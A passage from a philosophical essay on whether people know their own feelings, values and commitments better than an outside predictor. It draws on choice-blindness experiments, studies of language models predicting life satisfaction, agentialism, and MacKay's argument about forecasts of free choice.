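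Outsiders can also do better at forecasting. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 students each met one of eight men. Each woman made her forecast after seeing either the man's profile and photograph or another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed meeting him. She then saw the other information before the date, so all the women went in knowing the same things. Those who had forecast from the stranger's report were more accurate. The published comparison covers 25 women, presumably because the first woman to meet each man had no earlier report to read.

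A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to a peer's evaluation, gave the same result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the improvement at 30 to 60 per cent. The participants were university students, and 25 is a small number, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. According to Discover's *In terms of enjoyment, other people know you better than you do*, 84 per cent of the women still believed that they would forecast a date with a different man more accurately from information about him.

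These experiments count against Ruth if she claims to know how she will feel in April, or to remember exactly how bad November was. But in every case the researchers decided who was right by asking the person during the experience or just after it. In the speed-dating experiment, a forecast of a woman's enjoyment counted as accurate if it matched the rating she gave after her date. The outsider's advantage also came from a first-person report, by a woman who had already met the man.

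### Predicting life satisfaction with language models

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested whether four language models could predict how satisfied people said they were with their lives. They used World Values Survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries and gave the models a description of each person, including age, income, health and how free the person felt. The models' predictions were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression fitted to other people's answers in the same survey.

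These errors are large. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) reports that answers to the same question have a standard deviation of about 2.17 points within income groups. If the answers follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, guessing the mean for everyone would be off by about 1.7 points on average (0.8 × 2.17). The weakest of the four models did no better than such a guess, and regression removed only about a fifth of the error.

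In September 2026, Powdthavee tested six models much newer than the four in the 2025 study, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 93,901 people in 66 countries. The study concerns how widely the predictions vary, not how accurate they are for each person. All six models made people look too much alike, with predictions within income groups spread 24 to 60 per cent less widely than people's own answers. They correctly predicted more variation among the poor than among most of the better-off, but often misjudged how many people were very dissatisfied.

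Regression also narrowed the spread, so the effect isn't specific to language models. The best single guess about a person is usually close to the average for people with similar recorded traits. If two women have the same age, income and religion, a model tends to give them similar scores, even if one would answer three and the other eight.

This approach is least accurate for dissatisfied people, who are also the most likely to object. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found the largest errors among people who rated their satisfaction at four or below. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) used a Danish government survey of 19,000 people, and language models classified their satisfaction with 93.74 per cent accuracy, but scored only 73.21 per cent on a measure that gives equal weight to each category, however common it is. The gap suggests that the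 models did much worse with the rarer category, presumably the dissatisfied.

None of this limits what a better predictor could do. Powdthavee gave the models only about forty facts and answers per person, and ran several with reasoning switched off. A digital twin, a model that answers questions as one particular person would, could draw on years of records and might predict Ruth's answer of three out of ten exactly.

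A model that learns from people's answers would still only be predicting answers, and if Haybron is right that some of them are wrong, it will reproduce the errors. On an ordinary afternoon, it would correctly predict that the refrigerator's owner would say that nothing was bothering her. To find out that the noise was spoiling her day, the ruler would need other evidence, such as bodily signs of stress, calibrated on people who had noticed how they felt.

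## Values: finding out what one cares about

Ruth also says that she cares about seeing the stars. To value something is to have a standing pattern of wanting, feeling, choosing and judging that favours it, which lasts longer than a headache or a bad evening. If Ruth values the night sky, she usually wants to see it, enjoys it when she can, misses it when she can't, sometimes gives something up for it, and thinks it worth caring about. Any of these can be missing on a particular night, for example if she is too tired to go outside. But if nearly all of them are missing nearly all the time, she does not value the stars, even if she says she does.

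Valuing something involves judging it important as well as wanting it. A smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes does not value smoking, although he wants it and keeps choosing it. Someone who thinks opera is important but finds every performance boring has little of the desire that valuing also involves.

### Why one look inward is not enough

When Ruth asks herself whether she cares about the stars, she may feel a pang of loss. The pang could come from a value, a passing mood or her dislike of the mayor. It belongs to a value only if it connects in the right way with what she wants, does and feels at other times, and she can't discover those connections by focusing on the pang.

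Paul Boghossian raised a general puzzle of this kind in 1989. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the puzzle runs roughly as follows:

1. A desire or belief is the state it is partly because of its relations to other states or to the person's surroundings.
2. A person could know about such a state by observing it inwardly, by inferring it from evidence, or on the basis of nothing at all.
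3. Inner observation would not reveal the relations.
4. Neither inference nor knowledge based on nothing would give the person truly privileged access.
5. So it is hard to see how anyone could have privileged access to their own desires and beliefs.

Tyler Burge and John Heil reject step 3. They think people can recognise a state without identifying the relations that make it what it is, much as a child recognises her aunt without consulting a family tree. This is plausible for a sudden wish for lemonade, but less so for a value, which lasts for years and may have no characteristic feeling to recognise it by. Krista Lawlor, among others, rejects step 4 and argues that access can be privileged even when it rests on inference. Her account fits values better.

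### "Have another"

In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) distinguishes two easily confused questions for Katherine, the mother who thinks "have another" beside her son's crib. One is whether to have a second child. The other is whether she wants one, and she could want one even if she decided against it.

As she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she notices that she is lingering over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, she feels something that could be envy. She tells herself "I think I want another" and waits to see whether she resists the idea. She also asks why she keeps returning to these thoughts, and a desire for another child would explain them.

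Then she notices that the child she imagines is always like the one she already has. Perhaps she really wants "to have him all over again". The memories and the envy fit that desire as well as they fit a desire for another child. A ruler that had recorded how slowly she packed the baby clothes would have to choose between the same two explanations.

Lawlor thinks Katherine can look for signs that she has found the right answer. If she has, the answer will explain why these thoughts occupy her, and her imaginings will probably change, with hope and practical plans replacing the old question. But these signs can mislead. Some people find uncertainty so uncomfortable that they settle on the first answer they think of and try to live by it. Katherine might also keep the baby clothes just to try out the idea of wanting a child, and an observer could easily mistake that for evidence that she wanted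 one.

Lawlor does not apply this account to every desire. She grants that people may simply know that they want a headache to stop. People are least able to know their values this way, because the relevant evidence includes years of choices and feelings, only some of which they remember.

### Defending an answer one never gave

If people have to work out what they value, they might accept a wrong answer that appears to be their own. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment in 2005 that suggested a way to test this. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 trials, however, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice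 Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and 70 per cent were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by features that only the swapped face had. Psychologists call this effect *choice blindness*.

A preference between two strangers' faces is hardly a value, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same idea on moral opinions. They approached 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as large-scale government surveillance of email. The statements were on a slip of paper that came away when participants turned the page, exposing a version in which some statements were reversed. The ratings stayed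 in place, so someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed with permitting it.

The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one of the reversals. Fifty-three per cent argued for the opposite of their original view at least once, clearly enough that three independent raters all agreed they had done so. People were more likely to notice a reversal if their rating was extreme, but they missed almost a third of the reversals even at the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice.

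Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes a similar study during a Swedish general election. In it, 92 per cent of participants accepted and endorsed the altered political answers, and almost half were then willing to consider changing their vote.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes last. On a tablet, 140 people marked how far they agreed with 12 policy proposals. The software then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale, and they went over these and two unaltered answers with an experimenter. Half of the participants only had to confirm the answers, while the other half also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. They rated the same issues again a few minutes later and about a week later,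 before they learned of the manipulation. Their views had shifted both times, and the shifts were considerably larger among those who had explained the answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

The effect does not always last. Strandberg and colleagues note that in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), false feedback changed people's preferences for faces in the short term but had no effect a week later. This may be because people can argue themselves into supporting a policy more easily than into finding a face attractive.

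### Noticing without objecting

How often people report a swap varies widely with the method. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12 per cent of the altered answers in an experiment on paper and 41 per cent in one on a computer. The experiments differed in several ways, but one possible reason for the gap is that people know computers malfunction and do not expect marks on paper to change. A person who sees her own completed form may infer that she meant the answers on it.

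Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, raise the most serious objection, that many people notice the swap but say nothing. They ran two computer experiments with 64 people, who each saw 30 pairs of pictures and had eight of their choices swapped. With colour photographs, participants mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers told participants about the swaps, showed them all the pairs and asked which ones had been swapped. Participants picked out 83 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned, and on average each person wrongly picked fewer than one other pair. Their pupils had also widened at the swapped pictures, whether or not they said anything. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

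With black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so some of these participants may not have noticed the change. Silent noticing also explains less about the moral survey in the park. Hall and colleagues asked participants increasingly direct questions afterwards, and few claimed to have felt that anything was wrong, even after seeing how the trick worked.

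But politeness and trust also affect whether people report a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues staged a computer failure halfway through a task with faces. An actor playing a researcher fixed it either confidently or with obvious difficulty. At the next swap, 44 per cent of participants who had seen the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11 per cent of those who had seen the competent one and 13 per cent of those who had seen no failure. By the last swap the groups no longer differed significantly. They also cite a 2013 study in which detection rose from 33 to 80 per cent when researchers used an interview designed to draw out how people had made their choice. If people can recover that much with help, they had not simply lost track of what they preferred.

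The effect can still be very large. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers, a task companies use to train AI systems. Wu then swapped the chosen answer for the other one 200 times, and participants failed to report 91 per cent of the swaps. But some of their justifications described the answer they had first chosen, so at least part of the original preference had survived.

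### Did they have a value to know?

The simplest explanation of these experiments is that people were cooperating with an experimenter who was waiting for them to explain the answers on the form. This accounts well for why people noticed false answers but said nothing, and for the effect of the incompetent researcher. It accounts less easily for views that were still different a week later, although people who began by going along with a false answer might have persuaded themselves as they explained it.

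Another reading is that people had no settled value to report and made up an answer each time someone asked. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to accept this, because it would mean that about half the Swedish population had no articulated attitude to the most visible moral issues of the day. It is also hard to reconcile with evidence that Strandberg and colleagues mention, including a study in which people's party loyalties stayed the same for almost four decades.

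A more modest version seems right. Someone can value both privacy and safety for years without settling which matters more when the police want to read email. She could sincerely defend either answer, so reversing her answer on a form would change her verdict without changing what she cares about. That would also explain why people argue so fluently for the position they had rejected.

The remaining interpretation is that people have settled values but don't know what they are. It would threaten first-person authority the most, but these experiments support it least. To show that someone was wrong about her own values, researchers would need evidence of her actual values from her choices and feelings over a long period. The experimenters had only a questionnaire or a few choices made minutes earlier.

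### What a complete record could reveal

A better predictor might have that evidence. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Martin says that his career matters most to him. The ruler's records show that in fifteen years he has turned down every job that would have taken him away from his brother, and that he sleeps badly whenever his brother is ill. Martin has never connected these facts, because the job offers came years apart and he had a different reason for refusing each one. The ruler could reasonably conclude that Martin values his brother more than his career, and Martin might well agree if it showed him the records.

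A better predictor threatens first-person authority over values more than over pain, because most of a value lies outside the present moment. Self-reports also matter less as a standard for values. Researchers need people's reports to find out which brain activity goes with pain. But Martin's choices are part of what it is for him to value his brother, so the ruler can observe much of that value without asking him. It would still need his reports, or measures calibrated on them, to learn how he felt.

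But a record can also mislead if someone has never had occasion to show what she values. Ruth has not looked at the stars in years, but until the lamps came she could see them whenever she liked and never had to choose between them and anything else. Lawlor observes that people sometimes realise they wanted something only when unexpected news disappoints them. Ruth's dismay at the lamps may be like that. If so, it is new evidence about what she values, and the ruler should add it to the record instead of using the old record to dismiss it.

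### Agnes and the offers of help

Agnes lives alone and says she values her independence. Over three years, neighbours and relatives have offered her help with shopping, lifts and paperwork 200 times, and she has accepted every time. The ruler can predict with near certainty that she will accept the next offer. Does it follow that she is wrong about her values?

A model can predict every choice Agnes makes without showing how much she values managing alone. Suppose she accepts an offer whenever its practical benefit, *b*, plus the pressure she feels to say yes, *p*, is greater than the value she places on managing alone, *v*. In one model, *b* is 3, *p* is 0 and *v* is 1, and she accepts because she hardly minds depending on others. In another, *b* is 3, *p* is 4 and *v* is 5, and she accepts although she minds a great deal. As long as the offers and the pressure stay the same, both models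 correctly predict all 200 choices.

The ruler could test which of these two models is right by arranging for some offers to come by letter, so that Agnes could ignore them without embarrassing anyone. This would reduce *p* to 0. Agnes would still accept if the first model were right. If the second were right, she would refuse, which would show that she had been accepting because of pressure.

It would still not know what the pressure was. Perhaps Agnes says yes because she cares about her neighbours and sees that they like to help. Her acceptances then express a value that outweighs her independence. Or perhaps she has never learned to refuse anyone to their face and regrets each acceptance within the hour, in which case her acceptances are mistakes. The number 4 is consistent with both. A ruler that wants to do right by her needs to know which is true, because it should stop people from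 pressing her only if her acceptances are mistakes.

Agnes may also mean something different by "independence". If she means living in her own house and making her own decisions, the lifts and the shopping keep her out of a care home. All 200 times she accepted help would then support what she says. The ruler might have misunderstood the word, and more records of the same kind would not necessarily reveal the error.

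This is a strong reply to the ruler, but it doesn't give Agnes the final say. The ruler knows how thousands of other people behave, so it could reasonably judge some explanations more likely than others. It could also check whether she seemed relieved or annoyed after a neighbour left. Agnes can add what she was thinking when she said yes, which the record leaves out, and whether she stands by that answer now. Both are useful evidence for telling her mistakes from her values. But people can be wrong about the causes of their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson found, and she may prefer the flattering explanation that her neighbours wore her down.

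The ruler could next show Agnes the list and ask her about it. She may say, "I suppose I like the company more than I realised." Her agreement would be some evidence that the ruler was right to correct her, but only weak evidence if the ruler had chosen what to show her. Participants in a study by Strandberg and colleagues changed their views after explaining false answers that looked like their own. If the ruler left out the occasions when Agnes managed alone and invited her to explain why she always wanted help, she might talk herself into a value she didn't have before. The ruler would do better to show her the whole record, let her dispute it, and ask again some weeks later.

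Even an honest conversation could change Agnes's values as well as reveal them. She may look at the list and say, "That is not how I want to live." A ruler that knew her well enough might have predicted this too, so the fact that people revise their values does not show that the ruler lacks information about them. The ruler is probably the better judge of how Agnes has lived for the past three years. But if she then says, "From now on I'll do my own shopping", she is no longer describing that pattern, and her 200 acceptances do not show that she is mistaken.

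## Commitment: deciding compared with being predicted

Ruth's "I will not accept the lamps" is more like Agnes's decision to do her own shopping than like a report of a headache. Suppose the ruler has sent every household a consent form for the lamp outside its windows, and in November Ruth says she won't sign hers. It would be odd to ask how she found this out, because she decided it after thinking about her headaches and the stars. But the ruler forecasts that she will sign by the end of March.

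Ruth and the ruler have both said whether she will sign, but they can be wrong in different ways. If she never signs, the ruler's forecast was mistaken, and saying that she should have signed wouldn't make it correct. If she does sign, her November statement was false, but she may think that her mistake was signing, because she got tired and gave in.

Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* emphasizes this difference. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Moran, Authority and Estrangement* (2003), a course handout on the book, Moran separates theoretical questions, which people answer by discovering a fact, from deliberative questions, which they answer by making a decision or commitment. "What will I wear?" is usually deliberative. Someone who says "I don't know how I feel about that" may mean that she can't identify her feelings, or that she hasn't made up her mind how to feel. "Will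 Ruth sign?" is a theoretical question for the ruler but a deliberative one for Ruth, who answers it by deciding "I will not sign."

### Answering by looking at the lamps

People answer many questions about their own minds without looking inward. Gareth Evans observed in 1982 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts, such as armies and treaties, as you would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because you look through the belief to whatever it is about. If the ruler asks Ruth whether she believes the lamps are harmful, she will answer by thinking about the lamps.

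This is a strange way to learn about oneself, since the lamps could be harmful without Ruth believing it. Alex Byrne explains that it works because nobody reasons from "the lamps are harmful" unless they already believe it. Anyone who reasons from there to "I believe the lamps are harmful" therefore reaches a true conclusion, even if the lamps are harmless.

Byrne treats this as a reliable procedure, much as an instrument can be reliable. Moran thinks that people have a right to use it because they are responsible for their attitudes, and argues roughly as follows:

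1. Nobody could think rationally unless they had the right to assume that their reasons shape their attitudes.
2. People can think rationally, so they have that right.
3. It entitles them to answer "Do I believe this?" by considering the reasons for thinking it true.

This is the best-known version of agentialism, and it extends naturally to intentions. If Ruth decides against signing because of her headaches, she doesn't need to study her past behaviour to learn what she intends.

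Akeel Bilgrami makes the stronger claim that nobody has commitments they are unaware of. He regards beliefs as commitments, and thinks that a person who has a commitment must be prepared to criticise herself when she doesn't live up to it and to try to do better. She could not do this without believing that she had the commitment. On this view, the ruler might discover that Ruth tends to give way to officials, but not that she is committed to giving way without knowing it.

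Victoria McGeer argues that when people say what they want or intend, they commit themselves to acting accordingly. They can therefore be excellent predictors of their own behaviour, "because we have the power to make these 'predictions' come true". If Ruth tells her neighbours that she won't sign, they will plan around it, and she has an ordinary obligation either to hold out or to tell them she has changed her mind. McGeer's account doesn't depend on any theory of rational thought, and it also covers desires, such as wanting to go to the beach. Moran's method fits desires less well because, as the MIT OpenCourseWare handout points out, people often want things they don't think desirable.

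### Deciding and knowing

Nishi Shah and David Velleman object that considering the facts may create a belief instead of revealing one. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Martin has never thought about the lamps when the ruler asks whether he opposes them. He considers the glare and the road accidents and concludes that he does, but his answer doesn't show that he opposed them before he was asked. He can't avoid the problem by resolving not to draw new conclusions, because he would first have to know which conclusions he had already drawn. The handout adds that people with firm opinions don't normally go through the facts again. Someone who has long thought O. J. Simpson guilty will simply say so, and the transparency method does not obviously explain how she knows that this is her opinion.

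The objection matters if the ruler wants to know how people felt before it asked. An answer made up on the spot is poor evidence of that, as the choice-blindness experiments also suggest. The objection applies much less to "I will not sign", since Ruth isn't claiming to have refused all along, and her refusal counts even if she only decided this morning. But this defence weakens the classical argument. Before Ruth decided, there was no refusal for the ruler to be ignorant of, so her statement does not give it a fact it had missed.

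A second objection is that controlling something is not the same as knowing about it. In the encyclopedia's example, I know where my dog is only if my belief depends on where the dog is. Agentialists describe the opposite dependence, in which the attitude depends on the person. A child pulling levers at random might control a crane without knowing what the crane was doing.

Agentialists can reply that control gives knowledge if people understand what they are choosing and their choices normally take effect. The person who picks the restaurant knows where dinner will be, while the guests have to ask. Sarah Paul similarly holds that deciding to do something normally suffices for intending to do it, so a person who consciously decides has good reason to believe that she has the intention. That seems enough to show that Ruth knows in November that she intends not to sign. It doesn't show that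 she knows what she will do in March, because intentions take effect much less reliably over four months than over a few seconds.

Bilgrami's theory allows for people to break their commitments, since a commitment requires only that a person be prepared to criticise herself and do better. Ruth might sign in March and be ashamed of it. But the theory would be empty if any statement of refusal counted as a commitment whatever the person did afterwards. If Ruth signed the next morning without a second thought, and did the same with every other form she had sworn not to sign, the ruler could reasonably conclude that she had never been committed. Her authority over her commitments therefore depends partly on a pattern of behaviour that the ruler can observe.

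### Told that she will give in

Suppose the ruler now shows Ruth its forecast. Of 100 earlier residents who resembled her and refused to sign a similar form, 80 signed it within five months, most after an official's third visit. What should she do with this information?

Ruth would be foolish to ignore the forecast. But she would also be wrong to think "I'm going to sign anyway, so I may as well do it now", as if her signature were something that would happen to her. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, describe the general problem as how to consider evidence when making a decision without turning the decision into an estimate of what one will do. In their example, you are considering running a marathon that assigns its starting places by lottery. You can only estimate whether you will win a place, but you can decide whether to keep training. Ruth can use the forecast to prepare,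 as a runner could after learning that most people drop out of training in the third week. For example, she can ask Martin to be there when the official comes for the third time.

It is harder to say what she should believe. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić considers people who promise or resolve to do something that they have evidence is difficult, such as giving up smoking or being faithful for life. They seem irrational if they believe, against the evidence, that they will succeed, and insincere if they say they will do it while believing they may well fail. Marušić answers that if something is important to us, we can rationally believe we will do it even though the evidence is against it. This does not extend to promises to do the impossible, because, as he says in the 3:AM interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, what is impossible is not up to us. Holding out until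 April is difficult for Ruth, but it is up to her, so on his view she can sincerely say "I will not sign" and believe it.

A cautious person might prefer to promise only to *try*. Marušić replies in *Promising to Try* (2015) that if promising to try to hold out means promising to resist the temptation to sign, Ruth is still promising something the evidence suggests she won't do. If it doesn't mean that, she has promised her neighbours too little.

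Marušić's own answer faces a serious objection. Suppose ten residents with records like Ruth's promise to hold out, and each believes that they will. If the past is a good guide, about eight of them are wrong. Ruth would expect most of the other nine to give in, so she needs some reason to think that she is different. She can't just say that the decision is up to her, because it is equally up to each of the others, or that holding out is important to her, because it was presumably important to many of the people who eventually signed. Marušić can reply that Ruth is deciding what to do, while anyone who counts up the likely failures is only predicting. But Ruth also uses her belief about March to make plans, including whether to ask Martin for help, and for that she needs an accurate estimate.

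The objection seems right about what Ruth should believe, but it doesn't make her promise insincere. *The Promising Puzzle* starts from the plausible principle that people should promise something only if they rationally believe they will do it, and notes that this would rule out many of our most important promises. The principle is probably too strict. If Ruth fully intends to hold out, warns her neighbours that it will be hard and arranges for Martin to come, she can commit herself without deceiving anyone or believing against the evidence, even if she thinks her chance of succeeding is only 50%.

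### A verdict from statistics

Some people would resent being shown the forecast at all. *Listening to algorithms* (*European Journal of Philosophy*, 2024) tries to explain why it seems out of place to ask an AI system what is in one's own mind. It compares this with the use of algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, a person feels entitled to be an exception to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence.

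A crude example shows why someone might feel this. Suppose that 98 of the 100 people in the town square one night smashed street lamps, and nobody knows which two did not. Martin was there, so it is 98 per cent likely that he smashed one, but most people would think it wrong to convict him on that basis alone. He could protest that the figures would be the same whether he was guilty or innocent. Ruth can similarly protest that the number of residents who signed, 80, will be the same whatever she decides. The paper argues that agentialism can justify the feeling. If Ruth's commitments are hers to settle by considering reasons, then a verdict about them that ignores her reasoning treats an open question as closed.

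The comparison is useful but imperfect. Martin either smashed a lamp or didn't, and he wants the court to look for better evidence. Ruth isn't asking for better evidence, because she hasn't yet done the thing the evidence would be about. The ruler may also have much more than group statistics. If it had modelled how Ruth in particular weighs her reasons, it would not be leaving her reasoning out. Agentialism also covers only attitudes that people form by making up their minds. Someone might feel just as uneasy when an algorithm told her that she had been depressed since June, but she didn't decide to be depressed, so that unease needs a different explanation.

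### MacKay's argument

Donald MacKay, a Scottish brain scientist, thought that even a perfect forecast of a person's choice might not be one that the person ought to accept. He argued for this in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). As Norman (2004) explains in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, MacKay granted for the sake of argument that physical laws determine everything that happens in the brain. Applied to Ruth, the argument runs:

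1. A scientist knows the state of Ruth's brain so exactly that she can calculate that Ruth will sign.
2. Any change in what Ruth believes involves a change in the state of her brain.
3. The scientist has made her calculation from a state in which Ruth does not believe the forecast.
4. If Ruth came to believe it, her brain would no longer be in that state, and the calculation would no longer support the forecast.
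5. So the scientist can be right to accept the forecast although Ruth would not be right to accept it.

Ruth might still sign after hearing the forecast. Step 4 means only that the original calculation would give her no reason to expect it.

MacKay (1960) argues in *Man as a Mechanism* that a scientist can allow for the effect of telling someone a forecast, but only for some forecasts. If reading a description of your breathing excites you and makes you breathe faster, the scientist can calculate the effect and adjust the description until it fits. He thinks this method fails when the description concerns what you believe, because your brain would already have to be in the state that reading the description was supposed to produce. MacKay's *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* gives the example of choosing porridge or prunes for breakfast. To give you a reliable forecast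 of your choice, a scientist would have to allow for the effect of the forecast, then for the effect of having allowed for it, and so on forever.

MacKay concludes that until you choose, there is no forecast of your choice that you would be right to accept and wrong to reject. By contrast, he says in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970) that anyone who accepts the theory and the data is committed to the predicted date of an eclipse, whether they like it or not. Once a sneeze has gone far enough, it is like an eclipse, because accepting the forecast makes no difference to whether you sneeze.

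### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

MacKay's endless regress is less of an obstacle than he thought. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, suggests that a forecaster could look directly for a forecast that remains true after people hear it. Suppose the ruler wants to announce what percentage of the town will sign, and people become more stubborn when they hear that many others will give in. If it announces *x* per cent, then 90 − *x*/2 per cent will sign. If it announces 90, only 45 per cent will sign. If it corrects the forecast to 45, then 67.5 per cent will sign, and if it corrects it again to 67.5, then 56.25 per cent will. These corrections never end, but they get closer and closer to 60, the forecast that will be true if announced, and the ruler can find it directly by solving *x* = 90 − *x*/2.

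There may be no such solution when one person faces a yes-or-no choice. If Ruth is contrary, she will refuse when the ruler tells her she will sign, and sign when it tells her she will refuse. Even if the ruler knows exactly how she will react, either forecast would become false once she heard it. If she is determined to refuse whatever anyone says, the ruler can tell her so and still be right. If she is suggestible, either forecast will come true, so the ruler would be choosing what she does by choosing what to tell her.

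MacKay argued that even when a forecast allows for its own effect, the outcome can still be up to the person. If a forecast will be true only if Ruth believes it, she would be right to believe it but not wrong to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would make it false. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay’s Contribution to Theology and Science*, finds this unconvincing. If physical laws determine that Ruth will believe the forecast, she cannot disbelieve it, yet MacKay's own definition of freedom requires that a person could falsify any forecast she knew about. Coghill gives the example of someone correctly predicting that he will have the full English without beans at his hotel breakfast. He would believe the prediction, but even if he didn't, he would presumably still leave the beans. MacKay's reply does not apply to a forecast like that, which comes true whether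 or not the person believes it.

The philosopher William Hasker, who debated with MacKay in 1978, objected that no forecast could meet MacKay's standard, so MacKay's conclusion was true but trivial. It would amount to little more than the claim that people have not made up their minds until they have made them up. Coghill remarks that this is not far from what MacKay wanted to establish.

A more modest version of MacKay's claim still holds. A correct forecast of someone's choice need not be one that the person would be right to accept, even if some correct forecasts are. Feucht (1999), in *Determinism and the Semidecidability of a Free Choice*, discusses forecasts which predict that the person will not believe them. Suppose the ruler predicts, "Ruth will sign, and she will not believe this forecast." Feucht thinks that such a forecast is neither definitely true nor definitely false, but if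 Ruth doesn't believe it and then signs, it seems to have been true. Yet she could never have been right to accept it, because accepting it would have made it false.

### Forecasts kept secret

The ruler can still make forecasts and keep them secret. MacKay admitted that if the brain is a determinate system, an observer with enough information could accurately forecast your choice of breakfast "as long as he kept quiet about it". MacKay thought your choice would still be a real one, because you have the power to falsify the forecast and the observer is only denying you the opportunity.

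Critics disliked the idea that a forecast could be true for the observer and not for the person it concerned. John Watkins tried to remove the oddity by making the forecast conditional, for example "If nobody tells Ruth, she will sign." Everyone can accept that, including Ruth, but once she has heard it she can't infer from it what she will do, because somebody has told her. MacKay partly accepted the criticism. He agreed that a person has no reason to deny that distant observers have a correct forecast of his choice, and would be deluding himself if he thought he could falsify their secret expectations. Norman compares the person's position to writing a blank cheque. If the ruler has sealed its forecast in an envelope, Ruth can believe that whatever is in the envelope is correct, but she may not be able to fill in the details and still believe it.

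Fink concludes that Ruth differs from the ruler only in her ignorance. She doesn't know what she will decide, and she couldn't deliberate if she regarded the matter as closed. He even thinks that someone could learn the outcome, think about something else for a while and then go back to deliberating, though he admits that this sounds a little schizophrenic. He seems right at least that the ruler knows something Ruth doesn't. MacKay's argument doesn't show that she has hidden evidence about March, or that the ruler has reason to doubt a forecast it has kept to itself.

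Ruth has a say in what will be true. Suppose she signs on 20 March, then opens the envelope and finds that the ruler predicted it. If the ruler made its forecast by working out how she would weigh her reasons, the forecast depended on how she would decide and did not cause her to sign. Had she been going to hold out, a good enough predictor would have written something else. Her say is only as good as her ability to act on it, and the ruler could take it away by sending officials every night until she was too tired to refuse. But when she says "I will not sign" in November, she is refusing, and the ruler would misunderstand her if it treated this as a poor guess about the spring and set it aside for its own better one. If it switched on her lamp then because she was going to consent in March, it would be doing so without her consent.

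## Tests of self-report against outside prediction

The ruler's forecast that Ruth will sign is easy to test, because by the end of March she will either have signed or not. It is harder to find out which of them is right about how her evenings feel or what sort of person she is. Researchers who compare people's accounts of themselves with an outsider's judgement must choose a standard of accuracy. An outsider can be more accurate than the person if the standard is a test score or a record of what the person did, but can only match the person if the standard is the person's own account.

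### People and their friends

The psychologist Simine Vazire points out in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) that self-knowledge is hard to assess without something to compare it with, and compares it with what friends and relatives know about the same person. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) predicts that the better judge will depend on the trait. People should know more than their friends about traits that are hard to see from outside, such as a tendency to worry, but less about traits that are very good or bad to have, because they have too much at stake to judge these calmly in themselves.

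Vazire gave 165 volunteers several tasks and used the results as an objective measure of their traits. According to WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), the volunteers judged their own anxiety more accurately than their friends did, but the friends were better judges of the volunteers' intelligence and creativity. Strangers judged extraversion as well as friends or the volunteers themselves did.

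Vazire reported to the Association for Psychological Science that friends gave higher ratings for intelligence and looks to people who really were cleverer or better-looking, while people's ratings of themselves had almost no relationship to reality, because some overestimated themselves and others underestimated. This doesn't fit the obvious explanation that people think too highly of themselves, since friends' ratings were often more flattering than people's own.

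In a later study, *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) gave performance tests to 233 14-year-olds and 215 18-year-olds and had them and their peers rate their abilities. Both the teenagers and their peers judged creativity with some accuracy, so friends may not have the advantage there that Vazire found. Among the 14-year-olds, only peers could judge verbal intelligence. *Believing in one's abilities*, which reviews this study and its successors, reports that people were mostly better than others at judging how well they understood themselves and other people.

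In a project report reproduced by Grantome, Vazire concludes that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better. This is much weaker than Mill's claim that each person's self-knowledge immeasurably surpasses what anyone else knows about them. But Vazire's conclusion is mostly about character and ability. It gives the ruler some reason to ask Martin whether Ruth is easy-going, but no reason to ask him whether her head hurts. Vazire advises trusting people about their own mental and emotional lives.

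### Facebook likes

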